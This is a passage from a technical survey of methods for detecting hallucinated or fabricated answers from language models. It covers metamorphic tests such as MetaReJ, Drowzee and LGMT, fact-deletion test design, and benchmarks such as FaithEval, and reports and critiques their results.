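*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to programming. Systems based on language models can fix faulty code and explain the fix. A programmer may rely on the explanation when deciding whether to accept the fix, and a wrong explanation is often a sign of a bad fix. The paper's method, MetaReJ, changes the faulty program and lets the explanations change with it. Rewording only the explanation is a weak test, because the reworded version tends to preserve the error.

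1. Variants. MetaReJ edits the faulty program in two ways. Some edits leave its behaviour alone, such as restructuring a chain of conditions, and others change what it does. It then runs the available tests and keeps a variant of the first kind only if it fails the same tests as the original, and one of the second kind only if it fails different tests.
2. New explanations. The model explains how to fix each variant. It sees the original repair while doing so, which keeps the new explanations tied to the claim under examination.
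3. Verdicts. The model judges whether each new explanation also applies to the original program. It should say "Yes" if the variant behaves the same way and "No" if it doesn't.
4. Score. With five variants of each kind, the score is the number of wrong verdicts divided by ten, counting "Not Sure" as half. MetaReJ flags the original explanation if the score is above 0.5.

MetaReJ's variants play the same parts as the rewordings and negations in MetaQA. In one example, a function could return a piece of text without first checking that the text existed. The repair system ThinkRepair explained the bug wrongly and produced a wrong repair that passed every available test. When MetaReJ restructured the function without changing its behaviour, ThinkRepair explained the fix as before, but then rejected this explanation for the original function. It also accepted, for the original, an explanation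 it had written for a variant with different behaviour. Both verdicts were violations, so ThinkRepair scored 1. Another system, ReInFix, had explained the bug correctly and gave the expected verdict both times, so it scored 0.

The second relation is less reliable than the first because a variant with changed behaviour may still contain the original bug alongside the new one. An explanation that covers both bugs would partly apply to the original program, so a model could answer "Yes" with some justification.

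Nguyen Tung and colleagues collected 1,756 explanations from three repair systems, and experienced programmers labeled 69% of them incorrect. The researchers measured detection with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. Precision would be misleading because flagging every explanation would achieve 0.69.

| Repair system (underlying model) | SelfCheckGPT | MetaQA | DrHall (one relation) | MetaReJ |
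|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair (CodeLlama 13B) | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.34 |
| ReInFix (GPT-4o) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| MORepair (CodeLlama 13B) | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

MetaQA was no better than guessing on two of the three systems. The comparison is unfair to DrHall because most of DrHall's relations don't suit code, which left only the question "Is this statement not true?" With ThinkRepair, that question led DrHall to flag nearly every explanation, right or wrong. This may be partly because "yes" could mean either that the statement is true or that it isn't.

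The experiments also fill the gap that MetaRAG left, at least for code. A test of this kind evidently needs both variants that change behaviour and variants that preserve it. Without those that change behaviour, MetaReJ's coefficients fell to between 0.06 and 0.20, because it missed most of the incorrect explanations. Without those that preserve behaviour, they fell to between 0.02 and 0.23, mainly because of false alarms.

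More surprisingly, detection got worse for all three systems when Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, gave the verdicts in place of the model under test. With ReInFix, the coefficient dropped from 0.43 to 0.29. Nguyen Tung and colleagues had expected an outside judge to add errors of its own. Using one also changes what the test measures, because a disagreement between two models doesn't show that either has contradicted itself.

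### Are fabricated answers unstable?

All these methods except MetaRAG assume that correct answers stay consistent under questioning and fabricated ones don't. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* gives the usual explanation that a model lacking the relevant fact answers anyway, and nothing makes it give the same answer the next time.

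Nguyen Tung and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing violation scores with the programmers' labels. Correct explanations averaged 0.10 and incorrect ones 0.73. This is good evidence that the two kinds differ, and it supports the first half of the assumption especially well. They also treat the score as a lower bound on the probability that an explanation is wrong, arguing that a model able to produce a correct explanation should also be able to check one. The bound can't be strict, since a few correct explanations scored 0.5 or more.

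The same figures show why a pass is weak evidence. About 31% of the explanations were correct, and 54% of all verdicts were violations. The share of violations that came from correct explanations was therefore

0.10 × 0.31 / 0.54 ≈ 0.06

Of the verdicts that were not violations, the share that came from incorrect explanations was

0.27 × 0.69 / 0.46 ≈ 0.41

A violation nearly always meant that the explanation was incorrect, but about two in five of the satisfied relations also came from incorrect explanations. The researchers examined a sample of these misses and found that the most common cause was that the model's later answers still supported its error.

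For general questions, the second half of the assumption looks weaker. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, SelfCheckGPT flagged only 31% of GPT-4o's wrong answers. For most of the rest, the fresh samples mainly repeated the error. SelfCheckGPT caught 47% of the wrong answers on HotpotQA but 22% on TruthfulQA, whose questions target misconceptions a model could have learned from many places in its training data. We would expect this difference if Farquhar and colleagues are right to separate arbitrary errors from learned ones.

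MetaQA did better on both datasets, catching 58% and 46%. Some errors are evidently stable when the model answers a question but not when it judges a statement. In the brain example, the question asks for a percentage, and the figure given in popular writing is "10%". The statement "humans use about 10% of their brains" also appears in many articles that debunk it, so a model may well label it a myth. This gives the tester a second chance to catch a stable error, but the error may still be missed because the same training data shaped both the answer and the verdict.

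Stability also depends on the settings. At a temperature of zero, a model will repeat almost any answer, and at a high enough temperature, its answers will vary even on well-known facts. Testers using these methods should therefore choose the threshold for the particular model and settings, ideally with a small labelled sample.

Zheng and colleagues regard consistent errors as a fundamental limitation of tests that compare meanings in this way. More rewordings won't expose such an error if the model accepts them all. To catch it, the tester needs information from outside the model's own output, such as the documents in MetaRAG or known facts from which to derive new questions by logic.

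## Deriving test questions from known facts by logic

A tester with a few reliable facts can use logic to derive many questions with known answers. If a temple is in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, the temple is in Japan. A model that denies this is wrong, even if it gives the same answer every time.

### Drowzee's rules

*Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives such questions automatically. It takes facts from Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata and stores each as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Kyoto, located in, Japan). The team collected about 1.65 million triples. Drowzee then applies rules written in Prolog, a programming language for logical deduction.

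| Rule | Stored facts | Derived fact |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Murakami is different from Haruki Uemura, a judoka | Uemura is different from Murakami |
| Inverse | Murakami was influenced by Richard Brautigan | Brautigan influenced Murakami |
| Transitivity | Murakami is located in Kyoto, and Kyoto in Japan | Murakami is located in Japan |

A negation rule marks the opposite of each stored fact as false, and a composite rule chains several steps. MetaQA also uses negation, but it negates the model's own unverified answer. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) adds mutual exclusivity, under which Paris can't be in both France and Germany.

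Each rule is valid only for some relations. Symmetry, for example, holds for "married to" but not for "mother of", so Drowzee has a dictionary of symmetric relations. A follow-up paper by Li, Song and colleagues (2025), *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning*, shows why this is needed. It allows symmetry for relations that are noun phrases and lists "place of birth" among them. Applied literally, the rule would turn "Barack Obama's place of birth is Honolulu" into "Honolulu's place of birth is Barack Obama".

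Guessing the rules from the data is risky too. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) describes a database in which "founder" looks symmetric because the software had merged it with "founder of". *Less but Sufficient* (2026) takes a more careful statistical approach for databases that come without rules, following random chains of relations and counting which relation the database stores between the two ends of each chain.

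Sound rules can also produce a wrong answer if the starting fact is false. The original Drowzee paper illustrates negation with the "fact" that Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, and derives that "Murakami did not win" is false. Bob Dylan won that prize, and the paper elsewhere uses the claim about Murakami as its example of a hallucination.

### From triple to verdict

The transitive example would go through Drowzee as follows.

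1. Facts. The database supplies (Murakami, located in, Kyoto) and (Kyoto, located in, Japan).
2. Derivation. Prolog derives (Murakami, located in, Japan).
3. Question. A template produces "Is it true that Haruki Murakami is located in Japan?", with the expected answer "Yes". The model must answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" and list the facts it used.
4. Comparison. Drowzee turns the model's listed facts into a small graph, with people and places as nodes and relations as edges. It builds a second graph from the stored facts and compares the two.
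5. Verdict. Drowzee reports a hallucination if the nodes or the edges are too dissimilar. It counts "I don't know" as a correct response.

The measure of similarity is the number of items the two graphs share, divided by the number of different items in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the model answers "No" because Murakami is located in Kyoto and Kyoto is located in China. The relations match, so the edges score 1. The nodes are Murakami, Kyoto and China in one graph and Murakami, Kyoto and Japan in the other. The graphs share two of the four distinct nodes, which gives a score of 0.5. This is below the threshold of 0.8, so Drowzee reports a hallucination caused by erroneous knowledge. Dissimilar edges would have indicated an erroneous inference instead.

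This measure penalizes harmless differences. A model that gave both stored facts and also mentioned one of Murakami's novels would score 3/4, or 0.75, on nodes and fail. The published procedure also never compares the final "Yes" or "No" with the derived answer, so if a model listed both facts correctly but wrongly concluded "No", its graph could still match perfectly.

Li and colleagues report that Drowzee judged all of 100 manually verified cases correctly. They also estimate that 99.6% of its reported hallucinations are real, but this figure is weaker than it looks. They had chosen the threshold with the help of 270 sample answers, all of which it classified correctly, and then applied Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that an unbroken run will continue:

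(270 + 1) / (270 + 2) ≈ 0.996

An estimate based on the same answers that guided the choice of threshold is likely to be too high.

### Results for nine models

Drowzee generated 7,200 questions in nine domains, including geography, health, history and mathematics. The two papers together cover GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes each of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Newer models have superseded all nine. Hallucination rates ranged from 24.7% for GPT-4 to 59.8% for one of the small open models, with GPT-4o at 28.1% and GPT-3.5 at 42.1%. Models generally did worst in natural science and mathematics.

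For the follow-up paper, Li and colleagues added 1,800 questions about time. One asks whether the cartoon series *Ben 10* was on air at some point between one and three years after 2000. The series ran from 2005 to 2008. The answer is "Yes" only if the starting year is at least 2005 − 3 = 2002 and at most 2008 − 1 = 2007, and 2000 is outside this range, so the answer is "No". Claude 3.5, which was not one of the nine models, gave the correct dates and then said they clearly fell between 2001 and 2003.

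On these questions about time, the nine models hallucinated at rates of 16.7% to 39.2%. Most of them used a single logical operation, while many of the other questions required a chain of facts, so the lower rates don't show that models reason better about time than about other matters.

### Checking agreement without a stored answer

Drowzee needs a database to compute the right answer, but *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs only two logically equivalent versions of a problem. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion, and the model labels the conclusion true, false or unknown given the premises. In one example, the premises are that all birds can fly and that Tweety is a bird, and the conclusion is that Tweety can fly. The follow-up input changes only the first premise, to "whatever can't fly isn't a bird".

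Both versions of that premise mean the same thing, so the answers should agree. This invariance relation is based on a theorem rather than a paraphrase. LGMT makes the change in first-order logic, a formal language with exact rules for words like "all", "some", "not" and "or". A language model then translates the altered formula into English.

Zhou and colleagues defined 20 relations and applied them to problems from three existing collections, which produced 76,298 candidate pairs. They tested a sample of 3,091 on GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, o4-mini and two DeepSeek models, most of which newer versions have since replaced. One of the relations didn't fit any of the problems. With instructions to reason step by step, Claude had the lowest violation rate, 20.8%, and DeepSeek Reasoner the highest, 29.4%. The type of change mattered more than the model:

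| Part changed | Example | Average violation rate | Range over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Reorder or repeat them | 16.3% | 10.6–21.9% |
| Form of a statement | "If A, then B" becomes "not A, or B" | 24.8% | 21.4–27.9% |
| Names | Replace meaningful words with arbitrary symbols | 33.1% | 27.8–36.5% |
| Conclusion | Add "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% | 26.3–40.2% |

The researchers also tried asking for a direct answer, giving worked examples, and combining worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. The combination gave violation rates from 17.2% to 26.0%. But a lower rate isn't always an improvement, as DeepSeek Reasoner's results without worked examples show:

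| Outcome for a pair | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 49.9% | 56.7% |
| Same wrong answer twice | 29.4% | 13.9% |
| Answers differ (violation) | 20.7% | 29.4% |

Reasoning step by step made the model more accurate, but it also made the model violate more relations because it repeated the same wrong answer less often. A tester who had only the violation rate would have preferred the less accurate setting.

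#### The audit of false reports

Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled 360 of the 4,613 violations to estimate how many were false alarms. GPT-5.4 first checked whether each English follow-up matched its formula and flagged 54 as doubtful. People then examined those 54 and confirmed five false alarms, four from bad translations and one from misreading the model's output, for a rate of about 1.4% (5/360). Nobody checked the other 306 by hand, so this figure is accurate only if GPT-5.4 missed few false alarms.

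The failure the study highlights suggests the true rate is higher. One premise is that a text summarization model "is trained with machine learning algorithms", and the conclusion is that it was trained with supervised learning. The other premises rule out the alternatives, so the conclusion is true. LGMT then replaced the meaningful words with symbols, and the model under test changed its answer to "Unknown". Zhou and colleagues count this as a reasoning failure.

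"Unknown" is the right answer to the second version. The original sentence implies that at least one algorithm trained the summarization model. The formula means only that *if* anything trained it, that thing was a machine learning algorithm, which doesn't imply that anything did. This error was already in the formula before LGMT changed any names. Comparing the new English with the new formula can't reveal it, because the two match.

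*LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026), a companion paper about the software, contains another doubtful case. The relation is double negation, which should preserve the meaning, but the English follow-up has only one "not". The model correctly changed its answer from "True" to "False", but the tool reported a violation. The software can check new relations with a theorem prover, but this doesn't guarantee that the English matches the formula.

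Two examples are too few to establish an error rate. But they come from the two groups with the highest violation rates (names and conclusions), so bad test items may explain part of the difference between groups.

Simpler relations leave less room for such errors. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) has a model compare people's birth dates and looks for cycles, such as Ann being born before Bob, Bob before Carl, and Carl before Ann. The tester can tell that at least one of those answers is wrong without knowing any birth dates or translating anything from logic.

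### Missing facts, bad reasoning and invented facts

A model may fail a derived question because it lacks a fact, reasons badly from facts it has, or invents one. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate models that don't hold the correct answer from models that hold it and still answer wrongly. They found the second kind of error in every model and dataset they examined. Neither kind of error shows whether the model fabricated anything. A model that lacks a fact can abstain by saying so, or it can make one up.

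Claude's answer about *Ben 10* was mostly a reasoning error. Its dates were right, and a reader could see from the answer itself that the conclusion didn't follow. Llama 2 7B gave a correct answer but supported it with false facts. Asked whether the Russian general Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war, it said yes. It then explained that Karbyshev was born in 1960, had fought in Chechnya and was alive during the Second World War, and it attributed these claims to the BBC and *The Moscow Times*. Karbyshev lived from 1880 to 1945. A test that checked only the "Yes" would have passed this answer, so asking for the supporting facts is one of Drowzee's most useful features.

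Other cases are harder to classify. Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a list of wildfires, nearly all without dates, and asked whether the first on the list had happened earliest. It answered yes and gave the fire's position on the list as the reason. They classified this as erroneous knowledge, but the model's stated reason is a bad inference. The answer is also a fabrication, since nothing in the list supported it.

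They attribute about half of the hallucinations to bad inference and about 40% to wrong knowledge, with some overlap, and conclude that weak reasoning is the main cause. The evidence for that ranking is thin, because GPT-4 assigned the causes, and people who reviewed 100 of its labels agreed with only about 71%. Errors at that rate could easily reverse a ten-point gap.

To separate the causes better, a tester can first ask about each stored fact on its own. If the model answers "I don't know", it probably lacks the fact. If it gives a specific false answer, it has either made the answer up or learned the fact wrongly. The tester can then repeat the derived question with the stored facts in the prompt. If the model still fails, the problem is probably its reasoning. When Li and colleagues supplied the relevant knowledge in the Karbyshev case, the model's response returned to normal, which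 suggests that it had filled a gap in its knowledge with fabrications.

A symmetric relation, such as marriage, can show how often a model fills such gaps. The *Auditing* study examined GPTKB, a database of statements obtained from GPT-4.1, and took 100 cases where the database named a person's spouse but lacked the reverse statement. When asked for the reverse, GPT-4.1 gave the matching name in 9% of cases, gave no name in 13%, and hallucinated in the remaining 78%. The test can't show which half of a mismatched pair is false, because the original statement also came from the model.

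LGMT supplies the premises, so a gap in the model's knowledge should rarely explain a violation. That makes it a better test of reasoning than Drowzee but a poor test for fabrication. In one of its problems, Tom is a citizen of Lawton Park, a neighbourhood in Seattle, and the conclusion is that he is a citizen of Washington. The expected answer is "Unknown", because the premises don't include the fact that Seattle is in Washington. A model that answers "True" to every version satisfies the relation but gets the problem wrong, because it has used this real fact rather than invented one.

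## How to design a test that edits a required fact

LGMT changes premises without changing the correct answer. A tester looking for fabrication can instead change a fact the answer depends on. The model's response should then change too. If the tester removes the fact and the model still gives a specific answer, it has probably made that answer up.

### Finding the required fact

A context settles a question if a careful reader could work out a single answer from it. When a context settles a question, a required fact is any fact in the context whose removal would leave the question unsettled. In the text about the invented chemist Marta Kolb, her birth in Linz is a required fact for the question of where she was born, but her studies in Graz are not.

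A text can state the same fact in several places. If a later paragraph mentions that Kolb "moved back to her native Linz", deleting the sentence that gives her birthplace leaves the answer in the text, and a model that still answers "Linz" is answering correctly from the text. The tester has to remove every statement of the fact and anything from which a reader could infer it.

A context may also contain two separate routes to the answer. If it says that Marta was born in the same town as her brother Emil, and that Emil was born in Linz, the sentence about Marta's own birthplace is no longer required. Multiple routes are common in public datasets. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) found more than one route in the evidence for 38% of the questions in HotpotQA, 19% in MuSiQue and 46% in 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions all require several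 linked facts.

Background knowledge can also supply an answer that the text doesn't state. If the text says that Kolb was born in the city where Johannes Kepler taught from 1612 to 1626, a historian could answer "Linz" without seeing the name. The tester has to decide whether such a text settles the question. Testers usually rule out background knowledge by telling the model to answer only from the text.

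### The response each edit calls for

These are the edits and the responses they require, for the question of where Kolb was born:

| Edit | What the text now says | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Kolb was born in Linz." | Linz |
| Deletion | Nothing about her birthplace | The text doesn't give it |
| Contradiction | Linz in one sentence, Steyr in another | The text conflicts: Linz or Steyr |
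| Contradiction with a rule | The same, plus a note that the second source is the reliable one | Steyr |
| Corruption, plausible value | "Kolb was born in Wels." | Wels |
| Corruption, unreadable value | "Kolb was born in ####." | The birthplace is unreadable |
| Control: paraphrase | "Kolb's birthplace was Linz." | Linz |
| Control: irrelevant deletion | Linz as before, but a sentence about her dog is gone | Linz |

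The model should also flag an impossible value, such as a year of death that comes before the year of birth.

Some violations in this table are not fabrications. If the text gives both Linz and Steyr and the model answers "Steyr" without mentioning the conflict, it has left out something important, but the text supports its answer. Answering "Salzburg" would be a fabrication, as would naming a specific city after the value has been deleted or made unreadable, because nothing in the text supports either answer. A tester who counts the violations from all the edits as fabrications will therefore overstate the fabrication rate.

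The last two rows are control edits. They show whether the model reacts to the missing fact or merely to signs of editing, such as an abrupt jump between sentences. They work best when they resemble the real edit. For example, if the required fact took up twelve words in the second paragraph, the irrelevant sentence should be about as long and come from nearby. The instructions should be identical for every version of the text.

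### Why the people are invented

If a tester deletes Marie Curie's birthplace from a biography, the model may still answer "Warsaw" from memory, which breaks the instruction to use only the text but isn't a fabrication. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, call this internal knowledge leakage and measure it as the probability that a model gives the correct answer when the context is insufficient. All 39 models they tested showed some leakage, and in most model families the larger models showed more. So a deletion test about real people can make a model look more prone to fabrication only because it has memorized more facts.

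Another option is to keep the real person and change the fact, for example by writing that Curie was born in Lyon. An answer from memory then differs from the text, so it is easy to spot. But the model may have good reason to distrust this claim, and much less reason to doubt that an unknown chemist was born in Wels. When Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, it answered 85% of the questions correctly with true contexts, but gave the answer in the text only 30% of the time when the contexts contradicted real-world knowledge. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a similar problem in a Claude Sonnet model, which reported documents faithfully only 66.7% of the time when they made opposing claims, and only 10.3% of the time when it reasoned step by step first, often because it treated the source as a parody or a thought experiment.

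An invented name can make the answer easier to guess. "Marta Kolb" sounds Austrian or German, so a model asked for her nationality could guess well without evidence. A year or a street number is harder to guess. The name may also belong to a real person, which the tester can check with a web search.

Using an invented fact makes it easy to notice when a deleted fact is still available to the model. Meng and colleagues illustrate deletion with a text saying that Mara Lin founded Cedar Museum and was born in Bellhaven. After the second statement is deleted, one of their systems correctly says that the evidence doesn't include her birthplace, and another still answers "Bellhaven". A model that saw only the edited text could give that answer only if it happened to invent the same name. If a real test produced this result, the most likely explanation would be that the deleted fact was still available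 somewhere, perhaps in a search result or earlier in the conversation. A wrong city that appears nowhere in the material would be much clearer evidence of fabrication.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester writes 200 short texts, each about a different invented person, with one question per text.

1. Source inputs. The model reads the full texts and answers 180 of the 200 questions correctly. The tester sets the other 20 aside, because a model that couldn't use the fact when it was there tells us little when it is missing.
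2. Deletion. The tester removes the required fact from each of the 180 texts and asks again in a new conversation.
3. Check. The model abstains on 153 questions and gives a specific answer to 27.
4. Rate. The fabrication rate is 27/180, or 15%.

With only 180 questions, the underlying rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way of estimating the range. If p is the measured rate, n the number of questions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

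[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.15 and n = 180, the Wilson interval is 0.157 ± 0.052, or about 10.5% to 20.9%. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives much the same result here but is unreliable when p is near zero. If the model had fabricated nothing in 180 tries, the simpler formula would put the rate at exactly 0%, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to about 2.1%.

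The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If the tester made all 200 texts from five templates, a template that confused the model would produce many failures at once, and the true uncertainty would be larger than calculated. Meng and colleagues deal with a similar problem by resampling whole groups of questions that share a source.

#### Why over-abstention belongs beside the rate

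The 15% is hard to interpret without the control edits. Suppose this model abstains on 9 of 180 control edits, which is an over-abstention rate of 5%. A second model, tested on equally many questions, fabricates in only 9 cases after deletion but abstains on 72 of the control edits:

| | Fabrication after deletion | Over-abstention on control edits |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 15% | 5% |
| Second model | 5% | 40% |

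The second model fabricates a third as often as the first, but it also often declines to answer when the text has merely changed a little, so its caution has less to do with the missing fact than the fabrication rate alone suggests. A model that abstained whenever it noticed an edit would have a fabrication rate of 0%.

The tester can't measure over-abstention on the original texts from the questions that were kept, because the model answered all of them correctly. Any abstentions on the original texts are among the 20 discarded questions, so the tester should report how many of those were abstentions and how many were wrong answers.

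Real models differ in this way. Zhang and colleagues asked each question with a sufficient and an insufficient context. Olmo 3 7B answered in 12% of the cases with insufficient context, the lowest rate of the 39 models, but it also abstained in 48% of the cases with sufficient context, the highest rate. Qwen3.5 9B, with its reasoning mode on, answered in 17% of the insufficient cases and abstained in 9% of the sufficient ones. It both answered when the context was sufficient and abstained when it was insufficient on 75% of the questions, compared with 42% for Olmo.

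This last measure requires the model to respond correctly to both versions in a pair, and two separate averages can't replace it. Gemma 4 31B answered correctly 77% of the time when the context was sufficient and abstained 77% of the time when it wasn't, but it did both on only 58% of the questions.

### FaithEval, an early benchmark

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) contains about 4,900 problems with three kinds of faulty context, which correspond roughly to deletion, contradiction and corruption.

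- Unanswerable (about 2,400 problems). A language model rewrote passages from ten existing datasets to remove the support for the answer. In one problem, the passage compares car-poolers and transit users in Dallas in 2015, but the question is about 2009.
- Inconsistent (about 1,500). The model wrote a second version of a passage that supported a different answer, and the researchers put the two versions together. One problem gives two names for the tiger in *Life of Pi*.
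- Counterfactual (about 1,000). The model wrote a passage supporting a false answer to a school science question, such as the claim that wood is magnetic.

The instructions told the model under test to answer "unknown" in the first part and "conflict" in the second. In the third, it had to follow the passage.

Ming and colleagues tested 18 models released up to September 2024. Removing the supporting evidence lowered accuracy by between 13.6 and 68.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell the most for Phi-3-medium, which answered 75.8% of the original questions correctly but recognized only 7.4% of the unanswerable ones. On inconsistent contexts, the Phi-3 models averaged 5.8% accuracy and the GPT-4 models 89.35%. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage, but followed the false passages only 47.5% of the time.

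Many of GPT-4o's failures on the false passages were presumably true answers from memory, so they show poor faithfulness to the context but tell us little about fabrication. The unanswerable part has a milder form of the same problem, because its passages are mostly about real things and the scoring marks every answer other than "unknown" as wrong, whether the model remembered it or made it up.

As a control, Ming and colleagues also gave two models ordinary, consistent passages with the instruction to answer "conflict" if the passage contained conflicting information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. Telling a model to look for a fault evidently lowers its accuracy even when the passage has none.

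Later models did not do much better at first. Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) ran all three parts in *aiXamine* and reported overall scores of 67.8% for ChatGPT-4o, 63.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 59.8% for Grok 3 and 58.4% for DeepSeek Chat. These scores combine the three parts, so a model that invents answers can score the same as one that rejects the premise that wood is magnetic.

For recent models, the nearest comparison comes from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which some questions can't be answered from the passage provided. *SAGE-QA* (2026) reports that frontier models, including versions of Claude and Gemini, wrongly answered 8.5% to 11.3% of these questions. Open-weight models without extra training for the task answered 29% to 51%. The best models have become better at abstaining, but they still answer about one in ten unanswerable questions, which is a lot for systems that people trust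 to read documents.

### Six kinds of evidence edit

Meng and colleagues used a wider range of edits, with six kinds and 300 pairs of original and edited evidence for each. Their models were all trained from Qwen2.5 7B, a small and fairly old model, to search for passages, read them and give answers with citations. The paper mainly presents a training method, PCCC-RL, which replays some of the model's decisions with a different choice to find out which decisions helped. The edits were not used in training.

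The table compares PCCC-RL with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its final score. Each percentage is based on 2,400 results, from eight separately trained models tested on the same 300 pairs.

| Edit | Required response | Ordinary training | PCCC-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same supported answer | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| Irrelevant insertion | Same supported answer | 91.0% | 93.8% |
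| Deletion | Say the evidence is insufficient, or use another valid route | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Relation, such as "founded" to "bought" | Follow and cite the changed statement | 58.8% | 69.4% |
| Scope, such as "all" to "not all" | Follow and cite the changed statement | 50.6% | 62.3% |
| Value, such as a different date | Follow and cite the changed statement | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows are the control edits. Even with the better method, about 8% of paraphrases led to a wrong response although nothing relevant had changed. Subtracting this 8% from the 25% failure rate for deletion would be a mistake, because a model that loses confidence after any edit fails the paraphrase test but may pass the deletion test for the same reason.

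Scope was the hardest edit, and PCCC-RL scored slightly below another training method on it (62.3% against 62.8%). In one case, the text states that not all of six sensors passed a test, and the model's output states that some of them passed. This doesn't follow, because all six could have failed. Most people would probably draw the same conclusion in conversation, so the failure may be due as much to the strict standard as to the model.

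The failure rates are also weak evidence of how often the model fabricates in normal use. Three raters examined answers to 600 unedited prompts and found unsupported claims or similar faults in 7.7% of PCCC-RL's answers. A deletion test produces more failures because every prompt is missing a required fact, which may be rare in practice.

### How much labelling remains

A tester who deletes a required fact must know what the answer depends on, but doesn't need to know the answer itself. Supporters of metamorphic testing often say that it needs no labels, but this is only partly true for deletion.

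In a simple case, a tester who can identify the sentence about Linz as the required fact can also read the answer in it, and avoids only the work of checking whether the sentence is true. The tester avoids more work when the answer takes effort to compute. If a document lists the rents of 40 flats and the question is what they total, a tester can delete one rent and know that the total can no longer be worked out, without adding up the other 39.

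The most reliable way for testers to find out what an answer depends on is to write the context themselves, as in the worked example. They then know the required fact from the start, and a computer can fill a template with thousands of invented names and places. But short artificial texts may be easier for the model than the contracts or medical records it will face in practice.

Datasets such as HotpotQA already label the facts that support each answer, but these annotations may be incomplete. Meng and colleagues reviewed correct answers whose cited evidence didn't match the annotations. In 9% to 28% of them, depending on the dataset and training method, the model had used a valid route that the annotators had missed. Zhang and colleagues relied on similar annotations for their multi-step questions and kept all 1,000 edits. Gemma 4 31B answered 39% of those questions after the edit, compared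 with 20% of single-step questions. Routes to the answer that the edits left intact may explain part of the difference.

A language model can also find and remove the fact. This works on any document, but the edits need checking. When Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite 1,000 single-step contexts, two postgraduate students accepted 762. The students accepted 791 in another set of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues consider these rates high, but if all the rejected edits had left the answer in place, a perfect model would have seemed to fabricate on 21% to 24% of the questions, more than the 15% in the worked example. Ming and colleagues had a judge screen the rewritten contexts before people saw them, and annotators then agreed on more than 98% of the unanswerable ones.

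The easiest way to find required facts is to use the model under test. The tester deletes one sentence at a time and treats a sentence as required if the answer changes without it. This needs no labelling, but it is circular, because a model that repeats or invents an answer without the fact will make the fact look unnecessary. The tester would then discard the cases the test was meant to find. Using a different model for this step helps if it doesn't share the same weakness. Deleting single sentences also fails when the text states the fact twice, since neither deletion changes the answer.

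Checking a deletion can take longer than finding the answer. A reader can stop at the clause that answers a question in a 50-page contract, but a tester who deletes that answer has to read the whole contract to confirm that it no longer answers the question. For long documents, a tester may save time by adding a short invented passage and asking about that instead.

The tester also needs a way to sort the responses into abstentions and specific answers. Ming and colleagues looked for the word "unknown", and accepting a wider list of phrases changed the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues used a judge. Both methods can recognize an abstention without the true answer. The worked example used the true answers in its first step, to select the 180 questions that the model had answered correctly. Without an answer key, the tester could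 keep every question that received a specific answer in that step, but these would include some that the model had answered incorrectly even when the fact was present.

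## Deleting a required fact

When researchers remove the information a question depends on, models often answer anyway. Many of these answers come from training data or are inferred from the remaining information, so they aren't fabrications. Experimenters have removed whole passages, numbers from maths problems, images, and the correct options from exams. These designs differ a lot in how well they rule out recall and inference.

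### Removing or replacing the whole passage

Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, tested six models on four question-answering datasets, three of them scientific. They asked each question with its original passage, with no passage, and with an irrelevant passage taken from another question. The instructions told the model to answer "Unanswerable" when it wasn't sure. On SQuAD 2.0, the general-knowledge dataset, four of the models abstained at these rates on questions that the original passage answers:

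| | Original passage | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 41% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 13% | 84% |
| Flan-T5 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

As a control, Wen and colleagues also added an irrelevant passage to the original one. The four models abstained about as often as they had without it.

Removing the passage turned many items into trivia questions, such as which pumps industrial boilers typically use, and GPT-3.5 could answer some from memory. An irrelevant passage probably made it clearer that the answer should have come from the text. In BioASQ, a set of yes/no questions about biomedicine, GPT-3.5 answered correctly in about 90% of the sampled cases where it failed to abstain.

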